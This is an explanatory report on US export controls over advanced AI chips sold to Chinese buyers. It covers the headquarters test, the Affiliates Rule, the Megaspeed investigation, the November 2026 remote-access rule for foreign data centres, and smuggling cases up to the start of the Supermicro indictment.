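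BIS added the server maker Inspur Group to its Entity List in March 2023. It did not list the group's main server-making subsidiaries until March 2025, when it added six of them, five in China and one in Taiwan. Until then, those subsidiaries could legally buy American products that needed no licence for China, such as Nvidia's H20.

Inspur also has an American affiliate, Aivres Systems, which sells servers from San Jose, California. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025) cites legal experts who said that Aivres can buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is based in California and records its sales as a US company. A sale by Nvidia to a firm in San Jose is not an export, and the headquarters test applies only to destinations outside the United States. BIS probably could not put Aivres on the Entity List either, since the 2018 export control law provides for a list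 of "foreign persons".

Aivres must follow the export rules when it ships chips abroad, so it would break the law if it knowingly sent restricted chips to Inspur in China without a licence. But in 2024 it could sell them to a Malaysian company without a licence, as long as the buyer had no Chinese parent. Aivres sold Nvidia chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, whose ownership is now under investigation.

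### The headquarters test

The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023. Sellers need a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the buyer itself is in Tokyo and has never appeared on any list. But the test covers far fewer goods than the Entity List. It applies to advanced chips and products containing them, whereas a listing usually covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

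Which company is the ultimate parent is sometimes unclear, for instance if a Chinese firm and a Malaysian firm each own half of a data centre company. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, lawyers had wondered since 2023 whether a company could have several ultimate parents, and BIS had still not settled the question in 2026.

### How the test seemed to lapse

BIS originally put the test in section 744.23 of the regulations, which deals with end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licence requirement for upper-tier chips, which include the H100 and everything more powerful. This made a separate requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of those chips redundant, so BIS moved it into the worldwide requirement, in section 742.6. The test for lower-tier chips stayed in section 744.23.

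In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not say what would happen to the older licence requirement that it had folded into that rule. Some sellers concluded that they no longer needed a licence to supply upper-tier chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, where the 2023 rules had required no licence for other buyers.

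Under their reading, a seller would still have needed a licence to supply the subsidiary with a lower-tier chip, because that requirement had never changed, but not to supply it with a B200. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted this. Still, a seller reading the announcement had some reason to think that BIS had suspended the whole worldwide requirement, including the part about Chinese companies.

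BIS left the matter open for a year, and in the meantime the legal position became even more confused. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes the practical effect as probably limited, because the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

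On Friday 29 May, an unsigned paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded that Sunday in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said it was still enforcing the 2023 licence requirement for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule did not cover these buyers. In June it added, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that servers and other products containing the chips need a licence too.

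Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls, but trade lawyers saw the guidance as a clarification rather than a new restriction. On that reading, the requirement never lapsed, so chip sales made during the year of uncertainty were already illegal. The law firm Hogan Lovells warned that BIS could now pursue sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad on a "strict liability" basis, meaning it would not have to prove that the seller knew about the violation.

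BIS was more lenient with data centres, allowing "bona fide" operators to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", though it did not define "bona fide". Without this relief, an operator could have broken the law just by using chips it knew a seller had exported illegally. The relief also meant that a Chinese subsidiary that had bought B200s during the gap could probably keep running them.

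### How many chips went through the gap

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips exported. One unnamed person in the chip industry, whom Reuters described as having deep knowledge of the supply chain, told the agency that the number was in the hundreds of thousands, according to the Khaleej Times. Reuters gave no shipping records to support the estimate.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries had been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence and had "very likely" done so at scale. BIS denied that there had been a gap, saying the requirements had been in place since 2023. But Bloomberg found that administration officials spent the week after the guidance disputing in private whether their own policy had opened a loophole and whether companies had used it, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*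 (2026).

An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had clearly imposed the licence requirement on it in a separate letter. If so, Nvidia could not legally have sold the chips directly to these subsidiaries without a licence, whatever the published rules meant. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it. Many of Nvidia's chips reach data centres through server makers and distributors, and any of these without its own letter had only the published rules to follow.

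If the estimate is right, the 200,000 B200s would supply about 455,000 H100-equivalents, roughly twice the arithmetic capacity of all the H20s China imported before April 2025. That is a lot of chips for one year, given that Megaspeed, which Bloomberg identified as the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, imported about 136,000 in nearly three years. Chinese subsidiaries may well have bought large numbers, but a single anonymous source is weak evidence for hundreds of thousands.

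In November 2026 BIS made ownership less important in the countries where the gap had caused most concern. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and meets reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries, GZERO Media reported.

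### The Affiliates Rule

BIS tried to address unlisted subsidiaries more generally in September 2025. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. BIS modelled the rule on the Treasury Department's long-standing practice for financial sanctions.

Stakes held by different listed firms count together. Suppose one listed firm owns 30% of a company in Japan, another owns 20%, and an unlisted Japanese investor owns the remaining 50%. The listed firms' stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers the company. If the second firm sold one percentage point to the Japanese investor, the total would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer cover the company.

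The restrictions also apply down a chain of companies. If a listed firm owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a data centre operator, the rule covers both. The operator is covered even though the listed firm indirectly owns only 25% of it, because the holding company is itself restricted.

A listed firm with 40% of a company's shares might appoint most of the directors and control the company, yet the Affiliates Rule would not automatically apply because the stake is below 50%. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) explained that BIS regards significant minority stakes and other ties as a diversion risk, so sellers are supposed to check such buyers more carefully. The National Law Review adds that if a seller knows a listed company has a stake but cannot find out whether it reaches 50%, the seller has to resolve the doubt or get a licence.

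The table shows when a buyer's identity would make a licence necessary for an advanced AI chip under each test.

| Buyer | Entity List | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule, when in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted Japanese subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | No | Yes | No |
| Unlisted Japanese subsidiary of Inspur Group | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese company owned 30% and 20% by two listed Chinese firms, and 50% by a Japanese parent | No | Probably not | Yes |
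| Japanese company in which a listed Chinese firm has 40% of the shares and control of the board | No | Unclear | No |
| Aivres, buying in California | No | No | No |

The Affiliates Rule adds fairly little for AI chips because the headquarters test already covers ordinary foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule matters much more for other goods, such as components and manufacturing equipment, which have no headquarters test.

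The rule was useful in trade negotiations because it affected a great many Chinese-owned companies at once, and the United States could suspend it with one notice while leaving every named company on the Entity List. American manufacturers badly needed rare earths, which go into the magnets in electric motors and guided weapons. China refines most of the world's supply, and in October 2025 it announced new export controls on them. The two governments agreed to suspend both measures.

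The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when its one-year suspension began on 10 November 2025. The US and Chinese governments later extended their trade truce by two months, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to match, until 10 January 2027. The rule will return on that date unless BIS acts again. The National Law Review expects the rule to remain a negotiating tool either way.

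### Who owns Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips before US officials decided they could not trust it. It faces two separate allegations. One is that it is really a Chinese company, in which case the headquarters test would have made its purchases illegal without a licence. The other is that it sent some of the chips on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and US prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

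Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local ones. In March 2023 it changed its name to Megaspeed and a company called Huang Le Limited became its owner, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who had previously run a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road, became managing director.

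In November 2023, the month the headquarters test took effect, a new Singaporean company called Swiftdata became Megaspeed's sole owner. The timing may be a coincidence. Corporate records list Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the only director of both companies. The New York Times reported that Tan was based in Shanghai and owned Swiftdata, which it described as a shell company. At Swiftdata's registered address, reporters found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him.

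Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed's owner was a company headquartered outside China with no Chinese shareholders, which seems to be right on paper. But a human resources manager at Megaspeed told The New York Times that most of its directors were in China and rarely came to Singapore, and that most of its clients were Chinese. The newspaper could not establish where Megaspeed got its money. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traced the ownership, said only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

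Having Chinese clients is weak evidence of a violation, since renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was broadly legal at the time. Having directors in China is more serious, because investigators could argue that a company run from Shanghai has its real headquarters there. It would be more serious still if Tan were concealing a Chinese investor, but nobody has publicly identified one.

### What Megaspeed bought

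Megaspeed joined Nvidia's partner programme for cloud companies in 2023, which gave it priority access to new products. It named Alibaba as an "anchor partner". Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of the technology came from Aivres. One of the first shipments, for $25.4 million, contained servers with H800s.

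Bloomberg later found much larger totals by adding Indonesian customs records to the Malaysian ones. From its launch in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 chips, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's investigation. More than half were Blackwell chips. If half were B200s and the rest were as fast as H100s, all 136,000 chips together would have the computing power of about 223,000 H100s.

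Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule. An honest cloud company would also have had reason to hurry, since the rule would have made chips harder to buy in Southeast Asia.

More than 68,000 of the imported chips were Blackwells, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that Bloomberg said US officials had received. Nvidia said it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware there had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the warehouses held all the remaining Blackwells. In December 2025 it said it had identified "substantially" all the products and would visit again.

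A warehouse full of chips does not prove diversion, because data centres often wait for power or cooling. However, chips lose value quickly, so storing tens of thousands of them for more than six months would be costly for a cloud business. Inspectors also worry about unopened boxes because a company can ship the chips elsewhere after an inspection.

### The investigations

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. That September, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. People familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that officials suspected the company of sending some chips to China but had no conclusive evidence.

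In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

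Nvidia defended Megaspeed that October without mentioning the list. It told The New York Times that its staff had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud". It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but did not explain why.

Megaspeed seems to have kept getting chips despite being on Nvidia's list. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), McGuire said that the company went on buying chips, and he questioned whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. The customs records give him some support, because another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Megaspeed may have ordered those chips earlier or bought them from a server maker.

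In February 2025, Singapore opened its own investigation into whether companies including Megaspeed had made false declarations when they bought servers. The authorities did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed this offence, and said they had received limited information from the United States and other countries. But they concluded that she had played down her role in Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. Malaysia is investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary over possible diversion.

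In November 2026, Bloomberg found loan documents showing that a data centre in Shanghai had a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which the borrower, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered as collateral, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shanghai Shuoyao says it provided services to Megaspeed and had only an ordinary commercial relationship with it. Megaspeed had shown investors pictures of the planned data centre in a 2024 presentation without saying it was in China.

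The rack's serial number led to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, which would not say who had bought the rack. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* points out that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips to the site. The documents prove that restricted chips reached a business partner of Megaspeed in China, but not where the chips came from.

### The November 2026 listing

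On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four Megaspeed subsidiaries and Apex Enterprise Solutions to the Entity List. Alibaba owns Apex, a Singaporean company that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. The department has not explained the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which fits with a wish to protect the trade truce with China.

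McGuire thought the listing was too weak because BIS had left out the usual footnote that extends restrictions to foreign-made goods containing US technology. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, BIS replied that anyone exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed now breaks the law, wherever the chips come from. An official said other rules already give BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad.

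With the Affiliates Rule suspended, BIS had to name Megaspeed's subsidiaries one by one, and the listing will not automatically cover any new ones. If Megaspeed sets up another company in Malaysia or Singapore, the November data-centre rule will still require sellers to get a licence before sending it advanced chips. In a country outside that rule, a seller would have to work out whether the new company's ultimate parent was in Singapore or China.

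## Renting restricted chips in data centres outside China

When a Chinese company rents computing power abroad, its engineers use another company's servers, perhaps in Johor or Osaka, over the internet. The Chinese company doesn't buy or import any chips. Until November 2026, renting this way was generally legal, even for chips that the company would have needed a licence to buy for its own data centre abroad.

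### Why renting was legal

The legal basis for renting goes back to October 2008, when BIS received a question about cloud computing, in which customers run programs on another company's machines. BIS replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no controlled item (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). In response to another question in 2014, it advised that software is not exported when customers use it online without downloading it.

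Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that these opinions answered narrow questions about the provider's duties and BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for the cloud. The opinions also long predate large language models. But cloud companies relied on them, and BIS left them in place when it began to restrict AI chips.

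The 2023 headquarters test, which required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, also left room for renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it did not expressly cover chips that a foreign data centre bought in its own name and rented to such a company. The main exception was for military uses, as BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to a cloud company could need a licence if the seller knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons or military intelligence.

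Even companies on the Entity List could rent restricted chips. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company that the United States listed in 2019, used Nvidia's A100s through cloud providers and other third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Smugglers probably sent some of those chips on to China, but a company that could legally use them abroad had little reason to risk smuggling. Tang and Tran called remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

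### How a rental works

The Wall Street Journal described one arrangement in November 2025, involving a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. It worked like this:

1. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres, the Californian server maker affiliated with Inspur, in a domestic sale.
2. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers, containing about 2,300 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Sales to Indonesia needed no licence at the time unless the buyer had a Chinese parent.
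3. Indosat installed the racks in a data centre in Jakarta and remained their owner.
4. INF Tech paid Indosat for the use of the chips, which its staff could reach from China.

The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Tokyo company that used to sell marketing services, had about 15,000 Blackwell chips in a data centre near Osaka, and that most of their computing power was for Tencent. Tencent had obtained this computing power through a third company, so Tencent's name did not need to appear on Datasection's contract.

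The name on a lease does not always show who is using the chips. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet would have taken months. They used the data to train a model on about 300 servers, rented in the name of a company registered in Malaysia with Malaysian directors.

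The largest Chinese developers rented too. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, owned by a company called Aolani Cloud. This is the largest single deal with a reported number of chips. By TPP, those chips equal about 82,000 H100s, or more than a third of all the H20s that China imported before April 2025.

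The White House has said that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, used Nvidia chips in Thailand. Using them there was not in itself illegal, so the legality would depend on who had bought the chips, on whose behalf, and perhaps on how much of the data centre Moonshot occupied.

Nobody has published a total for rented chips. S&P Global put the Chinese share of leased data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, at about 65%. But data centres measure capacity in megawatts, and some of those megawatts power ordinary servers. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg that the largest cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly Western and mainly use their data centres themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. His statement and S&P Global's figure can both be true,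 since the big Western companies often build their own data centres instead of leasing space.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes a data centre's customers part of the licensing decision. A seller now needs a licence to send restricted chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the seller has "knowledge" that the data centre gives companies covered by the headquarters test, which are mostly Chinese, access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual scores, so the limit works out as follows:

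H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Nvidia also sells the B200 in racks of 72. The National Law Review calculated that four racks stay under the limit and a fifth exceeds it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the limit.

The wording seems to apply the limit to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400 H100s in the same building, the total would be 12.7 million TPP and the operator's suppliers would need a licence. The limit doesn't depend on the data centre's size, so an operator with 50,000 H100s can rent 750 of them to Chinese companies.

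All three of the deals with reported chip numbers are far above the limit:

| User | Owner of the chips | Reported chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | About 15,000, most of them for Tencent | Up to 540 million | Up to 45 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 (planned) | 1.3 billion | 108 |

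A cluster of 757 H100s, just under the limit, would have taken about five months instead of two to train DeepSeek's V3. Training a model at the 10^26-operation threshold that US officials used in 2025 would take the same cluster more than ten years at 40% of peak speed. The limit therefore prevents a Chinese company from training a leading model in a single rented data centre, but the company could still train a model like V3 there.

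### Licences, deadlines and exemptions

If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive and exceeds the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in importing the chips. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn their customers about this requirement, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

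Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case but has not said what would count in an applicant's favour. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has also not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time and is still waiting in February. Much of the rule's effect will depend on these decisions. ByteDance, for example, could lose tens of thousands of chips or receive a licence and keep them all.

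The exemption for recommender systems covers only those that exist solely to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the seller must file a report with BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that a system that generates new content does not qualify. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to choose which videos to show TikTok's users, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to train a chatbot during off-peak hours.

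The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies however the data centre uses the chips. When it reviews applications, BIS will consider how well the country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with American enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

A supplier using the exemption for American-owned buyers in these countries must send BIS a monthly report of the chips, the parties and the destination. The limit on Chinese customers still applies. For example, suppliers could fill a Microsoft data centre in Johor with B200s without a licence, but they would need one if they knew Microsoft would rent 334 of the chips to Alibaba.

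The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia without a licence may still be able to rent them from an American cloud company in Virginia. US officials can at least inspect a data centre there and subpoena its records, but the location of the chips makes no difference if the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers.

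### Splitting the work between sites

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which BIS defines as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data "as a unified whole", even if the link is only digital. An operator that runs 500 H100s in each of four buildings as one system therefore has to count all 2,000 together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

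A customer that rents from several unconnected operators is harder to deal with. Suppose a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten operators in ten countries. Each site would be under the limit, and the operators might not know about one another. The company would have 7,000 H100s, more than nine times the limit.

Scattered chips like these would be a poor substitute for one large cluster in conventional training, but they could run finished models or generate the attempted answers used to train reasoning models. If BIS found out that the customer was sharing work among the sites, it could argue that the customer itself had linked them.

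BIS could also object to this kind of splitting under the 2023 headquarters test. In the text accompanying the new rule, it stated that this test had always covered chips shipped on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was the "primary" remote user, with more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. The test has no minimum size, so a data centre with 100 H100s would fall under it if a Chinese tenant was going to use 60 of them. To avoid both tests, the company in the example would have to find ten operators with at least 1,400 H100s each.

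### Hiding behind intermediaries

The rule covers indirect as well as direct access, so putting a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese user does not avoid the licence requirement. It also covers some work that others do for Chinese companies. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and trains a model for a company in Shenzhen, the seller needs a licence once the computing power exceeds the limit, according to Holland & Knight. Without this provision, Chinese developers could avoid the rule by paying foreign firms to train their models.

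Checks on customers must cover ownership and control as well as headquarters. BIS wants to know about any direct or indirect control by people or companies in China, partly to prevent what it calls "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The licence test is narrower and depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Chinese control of a Singaporean customer is therefore a reason for a seller to investigate, but it is less clear whether control alone makes a licence necessary.

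These checks should identify customers like the tenant with the Malaysian directors. They would work if the operator asked who was paying the tenant and who was logging in, but would fail if it accepted a certificate of incorporation and the directors' passports. The rule gives operators a stronger reason to ask, but no new way to find out who controls an offshore holding company.

### What "knowledge" requires

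A seller breaks this rule only if it knows of the prohibited use or is aware that it is highly probable. Checking the company buying the servers used to be enough, but sellers now have to collect evidence of how that company checks its own customers and be able to show it to BIS. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

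This presumption matters most for colocation companies, which provide the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. The companies often cannot see who uses the machines. Most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An operator may therefore have to either break these agreements or lose its supply of chips.

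A seller is much safer if the data centre provides complete and convincing records that turn out to be false. BIS would then have to show that the seller ignored some other warning, such as a new company with no visible source of money ordering thousands of chips. The rule should therefore be quite effective against careless sales, but less so against careful fraud.

### Whether BIS has the authority

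The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

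The legal doubt comes from the 2018 export control law, which gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods within a foreign country, but does not mention remote access. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would add it. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it again in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and has not become law.

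The bill would define remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, where that use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licences for it, including for chips inside the United States. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that under existing law BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely. BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, according to WilmerHale. A company challenging the rule would cite both as evidence that BIS lacks this authority now.

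BIS can reasonably defend most of the rule. It already restricts exports based on how the buyer will use the goods, and renting them to a Chinese company is one such use. The 2018 law also defines a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a data centre that switches its chips from Malaysian customers to Chinese ones has arguably made a transfer, even though the chips haven't moved.

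This reasoning works less well for services that were already running. If a data centre rented 2,000 H100s to Tencent in October 2026 and does the same in March 2027, neither the use nor the user has changed, so it is unclear what BIS would be licensing. WilmerHale found that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would be breaking. But BIS may not need a prohibition, because it is threatening to restrict future exports, and it clearly has the power to refuse an operator its next shipment of chips.

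Law firms disagree most about whether earlier deals were legal. BIS advised companies to report themselves if they had broken the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions about earlier deals "contestable". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that US controls had not previously barred data centres from providing this kind of access.

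BIS's reading has some basis. If Datasection bought 15,000 chips because Tencent had agreed to use most of them, one could fairly say that it bought them for Tencent. The 2009 opinion does not rule this out, because it concerned providing a service, not the earlier shipment of hardware. But BIS published this interpretation three years after the rule it interprets, while companies were openly signing such leases. It would have trouble persuading a court to punish a seller for failing to anticipate it, though a seller might still prefer not to risk a court case.

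### First reactions

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in violation of those rules, and asked for shipping documents before accusing anyone. His ministry wanted Washington to clarify the licensing process and the treatment of services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official requirements.

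The ministry did not know which operators had Chinese customers, because it had never required them to say. It now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of restricted chips they import. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, so the law will probably come too late to help anyone meet the February deadline.

Amir, the second finance minister, promised that Malaysia would comply and played down the cost. The Malaysian bank CIMB thought the country had the most to lose in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, data centres would suffer six months of disruption and developers would postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, which would lower economic growth in 2027 by only 0.19 percentage points.

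China objected on 17 November, before the rule took effect. The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. Neither statement named a specific countermeasure. The trade truce, and with it the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, runs out on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before existing data centres need licences.

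## How smuggled chips reach Chinese buyers

Most smuggled AI chips start out in an ordinary sale. In the cases prosecutors have brought, the smugglers lied about the destination when they bought servers or circuit boards from established companies such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, a Californian company that builds Nvidia's chips into complete computers.

### From the manufacturer to China

Smugglers first lie to manufacturers about who the customer is. On 1 October 2026, US agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), Lui and his partners allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers with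 H100s and cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 per server.

The manufacturer's compliance staff are supposed to catch this lie by checking that the customer is real and has somewhere to put the machines. But they rely heavily on documents the customer supplies, and their employer wants to make the sale. Until November 2026, a sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent needed no licence, so BIS usually had no chance to check it.

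The next check is at the American port. A packing list showed Lui's 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, which looked like a legal export, so customs officers had little reason to stop the shipment. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

In the third country, smugglers make the goods harder to recognise. In the Supermicro case, a logistics company allegedly moved the servers into unmarked boxes. The manufacturer or BIS can visit the customer to check that the machines are still there, but the visit may come months after delivery, and the inspectors have to make sure the machines they see are real.

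The servers then leave for China, often through Hong Kong. Customs officers in the third country enforce only their own country's laws, and Malaysia did not require a permit for re-exporting such chips until July 2025. A shipment to Hong Kong already breaks US rules, but Hong Kong's authorities do not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

Once the chips are in mainland China, dealers can sell them openly. Nvidia can only refuse to repair or support them, which makes them less attractive to buyers.

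Each company or official along this route sees only one part of the journey, and each part can look legal.

### The Supermicro case

The largest case so far involves insiders at the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

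The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out how prosecutors think it worked:

1. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers from Supermicro. The indictment calls this company "Company-1".
2. The defendants and Company-1 gave Supermicro false records stating that Company-1 would use the servers itself.
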